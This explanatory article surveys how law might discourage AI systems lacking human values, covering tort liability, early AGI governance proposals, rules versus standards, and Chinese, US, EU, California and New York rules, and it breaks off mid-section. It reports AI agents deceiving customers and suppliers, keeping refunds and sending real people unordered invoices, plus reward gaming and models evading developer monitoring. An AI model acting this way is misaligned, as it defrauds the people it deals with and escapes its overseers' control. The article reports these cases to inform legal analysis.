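# Legal incentives against building AI systems that lack human values

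## What does it mean for the law to discourage AI systems that lack human values?

An AI system lacks human values if it pursues its task in ways most people would condemn, because nothing in its training made it take into account what they care about. Law can discourage such systems by making it expensive, difficult or unlawful to build or use them. The tools, most of them old, are lawsuits for damages, licences, technical standards and tests, and conditions that funders and public buyers attach to their money. Courts cannot fine or imprison software, so these tools all apply to people and companies, chiefly the *developer*, the company that trains a model, and the *deployer*, the business or person that puts it to use.

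Engineers use the word *alignment* for making an AI system's behaviour fit what people intend and value, and they call a system that falls short *misaligned*. Alignment work takes time and money, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to skimp on both. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that one irresponsible company can also weaken its competitors' reasons to be careful. Legal incentives are meant to counter these pressures by giving companies more reason to do the work.

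### Indifference, malice, faults and misuse

Suppose the owner of a small online shop uses an *AI agent* to run it and tells the agent to keep the business profitable. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A customer returns a faulty item worth $80. The agent promises a refund but doesn't pay it, because paying would reduce the month's profit, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The owner didn't want the fraud or know about it. The developer, whose product is a *frontier model* (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), didn't intend any fraud either and has never heard of the shop.

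The agent in this story caused harm through indifference. It would have paid if that had been more profitable, whereas a malicious system would have aimed at the customer's loss. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) similarly argues that "mere indifference to human values" could be enough to make far more powerful systems a threat to humanity. By human values, the paper means only the basic ones that nearly everyone shares, though even those are hard to put into words a court can apply.

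An ordinary software fault is also a different problem. A payment program with a misplaced decimal point may cost the customer money too, but only because it fails at its job, and a more competent program would not make the mistake. The shop's agent did its job by lying, so making it more competent without changing anything else would make it better at lying.

The last related problem is misuse by a person. If a swindler tells a sound AI system to write fake invoices, the wrong starts with the swindler, and fraud law has long covered such conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish this misuse from what they call autonomous misbehaviour. In their example, which resembles the shop case but is more serious, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. They also describe a case of carelessness, in which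 researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment. The company is at fault there for how it handled the test, whatever the model's values.

Milder versions of the shop's story have already happened. In a simulated business, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It finished the simulated year with $8,017, while its two rivals made $5,478 and $3,591. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs gave each of three newer models $500, a simulated vending machine and a year to make as much money as it could. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol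 kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven frontier models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that audited public software code. When email providers cut off its mass mailings, it sent real people 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for audits they had not ordered. The lab halted the run and voided the invoices. No model earned any revenue from a customer.

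These results do not measure how often a deployed agent would cheat. The instructions were about as bare as possible, and a shopkeeper who told the agent to deal honestly might see much less cheating. The results do slightly complicate the definition of a system that lacks human values. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". So the model showed some regard for the recipients but put the goal first. A system that fits the definition perfectly would have no such regard, but for actual models the practical question is probably how easily the task overrides it.

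### Where the law can act

The law can intervene at roughly four points in the life of an AI system: when someone funds it, when the developer trains it, when the developer releases it, and after it has done harm.

A government can refuse grants to projects that neglect safety, or fund alignment research directly. Later, once there are products to buy, public buyers such as ministries can refuse any AI agent whose developer has no evidence of how the agent treats the people it deals with.

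The shop's trouble began in training, since whatever made the agent so ready to break a promise was in the model before the owner saw it. A licensing regime could require developers to get permission before training a dangerous kind of model, and a regulator could require tests during training. But nobody knows at this stage what the finished model will do.

At release, there is a system to examine. Standards can set out what a developer must check, tests can put the agent in tempting situations (for example, when a refund would spoil the month's profit), and a licence to deploy can depend on the results. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer's proposal for an agency that certifies AI systems belongs to this stage, and partly to the next, because certification would reduce the developer's liability.

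After harm occurs, people can sue, and in grave cases the state can prosecute. A *safe harbour* also takes effect at this point, protecting developers from liability if they met stated conditions before the harm.

Lawyers sort these tools by timing. *Ex ante* regulation consists of rules that apply before any harm, and *ex post* liability is payment that a court orders afterward. Fines don't fit neatly into either category, and Van der Merwe and colleagues treat them as a separate route. A regulator imposes a fine after a company has broken a safety rule, even if there is no victim. Liability is also meant to prevent harm, since a developer that expects to pay for frauds its model commits has a reason to train the model differently now.

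A regulator has to write rules before the harm happens, usually knowing less about the technology than the companies do. A court can look at what went wrong and ask whether the company took enough care, but it can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment after a claim is filed. That delay is a serious weakness in a field where models go out of date within months. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to choose, but they want liability as a stopgap until regulation exists and as a supplement afterwards.

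Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024), in *Safeguarding human values*, describe a deep-rooted preference in American law for settling conflicts gradually as they arise rather than making rules in advance. The political scientist Robert Kagan named this preference "adversarial legalism". The paper also reports arguments for holding back on regulation: the technology is young, rigid rules could stifle it, and regulated companies may end up steering the regulator.

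### The basic terms of liability

A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. It differs from a crime, which the state prosecutes, and from a breach of contract, which depends on an agreement. In the shop's case, the customer can claim the $80 from the shop under the contract of sale, but has no agreement with the developer. Tort is therefore the obvious basis for a claim against the developer, and such a claim might affect how the developer trains its next model.

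Most tort claims of this kind would be for *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Besides an actual injury or loss, the claimant has to establish three things:

- *Duty*: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. In the United States, whose law van der Merwe and colleagues describe, everyone owes a general duty of this sort to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.
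- *Breach*: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken. Courts give heavy weight to a broken safety statute or a neglected industry standard, which is one way that ex ante rules feed into ex post liability.
- *Causation*: the breach led to the harm, through a chain of events that the law recognises. Courts usually refuse claims for injuries that nobody could have foreseen.

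The general duty covers harm to people's bodies and property. Courts are more cautious about other losses, such as when a customer has lost only money.

Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply the rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and they are slow to add others. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably be added if the systems became able, for example, to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

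*Products liability* is the body of rules on harm from defective products. It is partly strict and partly close to negligence, in proportions that vary by US state, though people often just call it strict. It may not apply to AI at all. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was that it doesn't, unless it is part of a physical object.

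Cheong and colleagues applied several branches of US law, including products liability, to five hypothetical cases of harm from generative AI. They rated a products liability claim as a "maybe" in the two cases involving physical danger and as unlikely in the other three. One of the two involved violence against gay and transgender people after an AI system had reinforced stereotypes, and the other involved self-harm by a user obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner. These ratings are scholars' judgments about invented facts and don't predict any particular verdict, but they suggest that a customer whose only injury is a missing refund would have a weak products liability claim.

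A claimant who wins receives *compensatory damages*, money to cover the loss. Here that would be $80 and perhaps some expenses, too little for a developer to notice. Courts can also award *punitive damages*, extra money meant to punish or deter, but they reserve these for especially bad conduct. A developer that honestly failed to foresee the agent's lie would be unlikely to owe them.

### Early proposals

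Writers were proposing legal controls on AI well before AI agents could run a shop. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected the proposals in a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published a version at the end of 2014. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the blog post announcing the report, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of its field, with 82 pages and over 250 references. The report covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, and two of its headings concern the law.

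Most of the proposals under "legal and economic controls" were meant to govern the machines rather than their makers. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about what AGIs want and more about whether they obey the law, especially property law. He suggested that if humans and AGIs both benefited from a shared legal system, AGIs might let humanity live on its savings, much as young people let pensioners keep theirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to the subject of this section by proposing laws that would require any AGI to be programmed to be safe and subservient to human desires. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies, thought legal and economic controls were inadequate alone but useful alongside other measures.

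Sotala and Yampolskiy were not persuaded that the law would protect people from AGIs. An AGI could respect everyone's property rights and still ruin people by manipulating them into bad bargains or selling them addictive things. It could also behave well while it was weak and conceal its goals until it was strong. Gains from trade would not protect people whose labour had lost its value. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Their main objection was that the proposal is circular. Holding powerful AGIs to the law would take similarly powerful enforcers that already had acceptable values, so someone would have to solve the alignment problem first. This is a strong argument against relying on AGIs to obey the law, but a much weaker one against rules for companies, which can already be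 sued.

The other heading, "regulate research", covered rules of that kind. Yampolskiy had proposed review boards modelled on those that vet medical experiments, with powers ranging from supervising research and limiting its funding to banning it. The judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson's plan, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered possibly the most detailed, was a treaty that would require states to regulate or even suspend research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". The law professor John McGinnis preferred that governments fund research into safe AGI instead of regulating development.

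The objections to regulation were practical. Regulation would have to be global, since one country that stayed out could undermine the others' efforts, and AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear programme. A country that feared losing the race might speed up. Nobody had drawn a clear line between AGI and ordinary software, so a regulator would struggle to define what the rules covered. Interest groups would lobby to shape the rules, and developers who thought the fears overblown might follow the letter of the rules but ignore their purpose.

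Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation, mainly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes and because other technologies had come under international control. They admitted that the most effective approach "remains unclear", and they thought AGI regulation unlikely in the near future because few academics then took the danger seriously. About ten years later, Cheong and colleagues could cite the European Union's AI Act, which has rules for high-risk systems and for the large general models that others build on.

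## Can a law state which values an AI system must have?

A legislature that wanted to stop AI agents from cheating customers could pass a statute stating the values that every AI system must have. Such a statute would face three problems: people disagree about values, general words like "fair" do not settle particular cases, and a company or a machine can comply with precise wording while defeating its purpose. Lawyers and economists have long studied these problems in other fields. Governments in China, the United States and Europe have nevertheless put values into AI law.

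### Disagreement, vagueness and loopholes

Suppose three legislators are drafting a duty for an AI system that answers a hospital's phone, and must decide whether it should put candour, kindness or privacy first when a relative asks about a dying patient. Ann's order is candour, kindness, privacy. Bob's is kindness, privacy, candour, and Cy's is privacy, candour, kindness. Majority voting produces no consistent ranking, because a majority prefers candour to kindness (Ann and Cy), kindness to privacy (Ann and Bob), and privacy to candour (Bob and Cy).

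The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few modest conditions, such as the condition that no single person dictates the result. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply this result to AI. They argue that a society must decide collectively which values to pursue, and that any such decision leaves the system misaligned with some people.

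The problem of disagreement about values is easy to exaggerate. Hardly anyone thinks a shop should promise a refund and then keep the money, so few people would object to a law against that. Disagreement matters most for politics, religion, sex and history.

People can also agree that AI agents should have a value, such as fairness, and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer who was in hospital sends an item back on day 31. People who all want AI agents to be fair will differ over whether the shop's AI agent may refuse the return.

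More precise wording creates another problem, because it can be satisfied without achieving its purpose. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system scored highly by circling around a few targets and never finished the race. People exploit poorly designed incentives too. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to tell customers that sound cars need work. With a statute, a company's lawyers can read the wording narrowly, and a model trained to meet its literal terms can find a way to do so that no lawyer thought of.

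### Rules and standards

How precise should such a law be? The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated this largely as a question of timing. Lawmakers give a *rule* its content before anyone acts. With a *standard*, a court or regulator supplies the content afterwards, when it judges what someone did. The shop agent's duty could take either form:

- *As a standard*: an AI agent that deals with consumers must treat them fairly.
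- *As a rule*: an AI agent that tells a consumer a refund is due must send the payment within three working days.

A legislature can write the standard with almost no work. To write the rule, it has to learn how online payments work and choose a deadline, then do the same for deliveries, warranties, cancellations and everything else an agent might handle.

Once the law is in force, however, the fairness standard costs more to follow and apply than a three-day limit. A developer can train and test a model against the limit, and a court can apply it by comparing two timestamps. Under the standard, the developer has to pay lawyers to predict what judges will think fair. It may still guess wrong and build an agent that cheats people, or one that gives refunds to anybody who complains. Each dispute also needs its own evidence and argument about fairness.

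Kaplow's analysis therefore depends heavily on how often the conduct occurs. Lawmakers work out a rule's content once, while companies and courts have to work out a standard's content repeatedly. If a situation is rare, or every instance is different, most of the effort of settling it in advance is wasted.

There are reasons to govern AI with both rules and standards. One model may have nearly the same conversation about refunds a million times, which is a strong reason to have a rule. But models also do things that no drafter would have listed, such as sending the unrequested invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial. A sensible statute would probably use rules for familiar cases and a standard for cases the rules don't cover, perhaps one borrowed from criminal law, where courts have already done much of the interpreting.

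Another well-known defect of rules is that they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. The refund rule misses an agent that never admits a refund is due. It also requires an agent to pay even after discovering that the returned parcel contained a brick. A rule need not be simple, so a drafter can add an exception for such cases. For this reason, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes between cases from the question of when that detail is supplied. But each exception takes effort to write and learn, and gives a determined developer another possible way around the rule.

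A precise rule can make unmeasured behaviour worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, which is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by test scores. Similarly, heavy fines for late refunds could lead a developer to perfect the timing of refunds and neglect whether the agent is honest about anything else.

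### Contracts with gaps

A standard influences people partly because they can guess how a court or their neighbours would react. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used the example of contracts to ask whether a machine can make such guesses too.

When one person hires another, the ideal agreement would specify the pay for every action in every possible circumstance. Economists call this a *complete contingent contract*, and nobody can write one. People fail to foresee events, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify everything. Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect a judge to know more later, as with a legal standard. Even a plain agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side expects the other to perform as written if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

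An AI system's objective has the same weakness. In the kind of training the paper discusses, designers write a *reward function*, a formula that scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to choose actions that score well. The designers can't foresee every situation either, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses as its main example a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. The robot learns the job in an empty room, and when someone later puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes would walk around it. The mover expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed, so reads the contract as if it contained a term about vases. Courts and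 social norms supply the missing term, and the mover can predict roughly what it will be.

Adding "do not break things" to the robot's instructions would fix this case but not others. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, so nobody would care about the vase. Or the patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against those actions when choosing what to do.

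The argument predates today's language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually explain why breaking a vase is wrong. Prediction is probably no longer the main obstacle. Qwen 3.8, which sent those invoices, had learned the norm to some extent but gave it too little weight. A statute that listed values for models to learn would add little to what they have already learned. To be useful, a statute would have to make developers train models to act on those values.

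Under the paper's proposal, a system would follow its community's norms "whatever [their] content," including cruel ones. Someone must still decide which community counts, and some governments have made that decision themselves.

### China's "core socialist values"

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of such services to adhere to "the core socialist values", in the translation that accompanies Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article also forbids inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The Measures apply only to services available to the public in China.

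The core socialist values are twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony, freedom, equality, integrity and friendliness. Many people abroad would accept most of them, but the words alone give very little guidance, and the state determines what they mean in practice.

The final text is milder than the April 2023 draft. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the government dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and now asks companies for effective measures instead of success in every case. Technical committees have told developers in detail which measures are good enough. Early requirements from National Technical Committee 260, a cybersecurity standards body, named more than 30 risks and included guidelines on answering questions about China's political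 system and history. They also covered keyword libraries, test questions and a separate set for checking when a model refuses to answer.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect in November 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, a company that sells compliance services, says it has 31 risk categories and a hard limit on training data. If more than 5% of a dataset is illegal or violates the core socialist values, the developer must clean it before filing the service with the regulator. In Kaplow's terms, China has a vague standard at the top and detailed rules underneath. The detailed rules largely solve the problem of vagueness for companies, but they let the state settle the disagreement about values for everyone.

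China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of China's AI rules intensified this year, driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, announced that its campaign against AI misuse had removed over 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator also reported that chatbot services, including Alibaba's Qwen, had tightened their review of training data and output.

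These figures come from the regulator and mostly concern people using AI to impersonate others, spread false information or publish vulgar material. They suggest that companies filter more, but they don't show that any model has come to weigh other people's interests. Qwen 3.8 sent its invoices even though integrity is among the twelve values. That trial was a single run by a private lab, and the Measures may not have applied to it, so it doesn't prove a violation. It does show that a model from a company under this regime can behave badly in ordinary commerce.

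The Measures' stated aim is to pay equal attention to development and security, and Chinese officials defend the campaign as compatible with the healthy growth of AI. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, notes that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are concerns around the world, but it links the guidance on politics and history to China's tightly censored internet. It also questions whether the stricter requirements can be enforced when competition is fierce and companies release new models so quickly. China's example shows that a government can impose values on AI systems by law, though it is much easier to test whether a system avoids forbidden subjects than whether it is honest or kind.

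### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

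The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures, which is a fair example of inaccurate output. Trump described the order's purpose more broadly. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying at the time, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

Neutrality is the harder principle to apply, and the order's wording makes it harder. The sentence that requires neutrality also names one side's ideas as the example of dogma. The order's description of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of serious research and serious dispute. Officials could disagree about whether a balanced summary of that research is neutral or ideological.

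The order still lets developers build in a partisan judgment if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it, and a vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. The second principle is therefore partly a duty of disclosure, which a buyer can check much more easily than neutrality.

AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the order to China's state-driven approach. The two are alike in that both governments picked out ideas they disliked and gave companies a reason to filter them. But China's Measures reach much further. They apply to services for the general public, while a company can avoid the American terms by not selling to federal agencies. The order says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" what private buyers get. It could still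 affect those buyers if a developer finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody.

Each agency must judge compliance itself, following guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has agencies look mainly at paperwork: the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. For sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for bias test results, such as responses to paired questions on political topics. Agencies should make compliance a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. OMB's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026)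 was adding the guidance to its purchasing rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buying for much of the government, spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a system complied. The June draft, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, required them to "ensure" it. Under that wording, a contractor breaks the contract whenever the model fails to comply, however hard the contractor tried, much as under strict liability. The June draft also let the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks it need not disclose beforehand.

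One trade group told GSA that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider to standards for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA largely gave way on this point. The final clause, which Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described for the news site FedScoop, took effect on October 19. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, a test closer to negligence. The clause keeps several ways to enforce this:

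- The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens safety guardrails.
- If the government ends an order because of the contractor's breach, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

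The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, and a formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

Reactions to the final text were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text still carries some risk of political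 misuse, but less than the drafts did.

The order's clearest effect so far is on the wording of contracts. Its effect on models is much harder to show, because vendors supply most of the evidence and have their own reasons to change a model between versions. Neither principle covers the shop agent's decision to keep the customer's money. If an agency bought such a system, though, the truth-seeking principle could cover the agent's claim that a refund is on its way when it isn't, because that is a false answer to a factual question.

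### Human-centric AI in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also names values. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The phrase guides how the Act is interpreted, but no regulator can fine a company merely for failing to be human-centric. The binding rules are narrower. They ban certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and require providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks to people's rights.

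The Charter gives these words a more settled meaning than "human-centric" could have. Courts have interpreted rights such as privacy and non-discrimination for years, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what they mean. The Charter also binds the EU's own institutions, so officials can't redefine a right to prohibit chatbot answers they dislike. This seems a better way to handle disagreement than the Chinese or American approach, because people who lose the political argument can still go to an independent court.

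It is slow, however, and leaves developers unsure what the law requires. Rights conflict, as candour and privacy did for the three legislators, and judges balance them case by case. To give companies clearer requirements, the Act relies on technical standards from European standards bodies. Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance, though regulators can step in later. Critics object that this lets engineers and industry representatives decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Defenders answer that a small company cannot design a product from a charter alone. Both are right. Courts have had little time to show how closely they will examine the standards.

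The Act might still not cover the shop's agent. Its list of high-risk uses does not include handling refunds for a web shop. Its ban on deceptive techniques applies only when the deception distorts a person's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A lie about an $80 refund would probably not meet that standard.

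## Can the law use crimes and civil wrongs as a substitute for a list of values?

Police can charge a shop assistant with tricking a customer out of $80 without first deciding whether honesty matters more than kindness. Legislatures defined theft and fraud long ago, and courts have spent centuries deciding the hard cases. Some recent laws and proposals apply this existing law to AI. Their test is whether a system's conduct would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human had done the same, not whether the system has the right values.

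This as-if-human test avoids much of the disagreement over values, because people who quarrel about religion and politics mostly accept the same law against theft. It is also less vague than a duty to be fair, since a developer's lawyers can look up what courts have treated as theft. Two American states use the test in their laws on frontier models, though in a very limited way.

### California's SB 53

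California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, uses the test to help define a *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

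- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", which roughly means using a lie to get someone's property. The shop's agent came close to that, but it kept only $80. It would have to cheat more than 12.5 million customers the same way to pass $1 billion, and a court might not treat all those lies as a single incident.

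The Act mostly requires disclosure, and it doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that might steal. Its heaviest duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

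All frontier developers, large or not, must publish basic information about each new model and report any *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation.

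Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers.

Another weakness is that each company writes the framework the state will hold it to. For example, the framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the Act doesn't set a minimum amount. A company that promises outside tests of every model risks a penalty if it skips one, so it is much safer to promise tests "where appropriate". Publishing the frameworks partly counters this incentive, because customers and journalists can compare them and ask why one company commits to so little.

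### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a broader version of the test. In the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the relevant conduct was any crime in the state's penal law that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". The harm still had to be enormous, but the law demanded more of large developers than California's did. They had to put appropriate safeguards in place, and could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

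Hochul objected to the bill when she signed it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it. The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed and replaced the original text. The new text, published by the New York State Senate, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the four listed crimes, and drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

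| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that count | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
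| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York kept some features that California lacks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that large frontier developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they operate a frontier model in the state, and must help pay to administer the law. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules, including additional reporting requirements. But the Act does not protect whistleblowers or let private citizens sue over violations.

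The shorter list of crimes is easier to apply, but it may fit the problem less well. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting production, and a leak then kills 60 people. A human who did this knowing the danger would have been reckless. Reckless killing is usually manslaughter, though prosecutors can sometimes argue for murder when the danger was extreme. New York's original wording clearly included reckless crimes, so it would have covered a similar leak that killed 100. The four-crime list may miss both leaks, even though a system that lacks human values is more likely to kill through indifference than malice.

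Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Federal law could override all these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

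Members of Congress have drafted at least two AI bills. One, a House proposal from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

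A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would put more in their place. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care and the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, a power close to licensing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

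### Can software intend to defraud?

Without the billion-dollar threshold, the as-if-human test could apply to the shop's agent. Suppose a human assistant had told the customer, "Send it back and I'll refund you," while planning to keep the money. To prove theft by false pretense, a prosecutor would roughly have to show that the assistant said something false, that the customer gave up the item because of it, and that the assistant knew it was false and meant to cheat.

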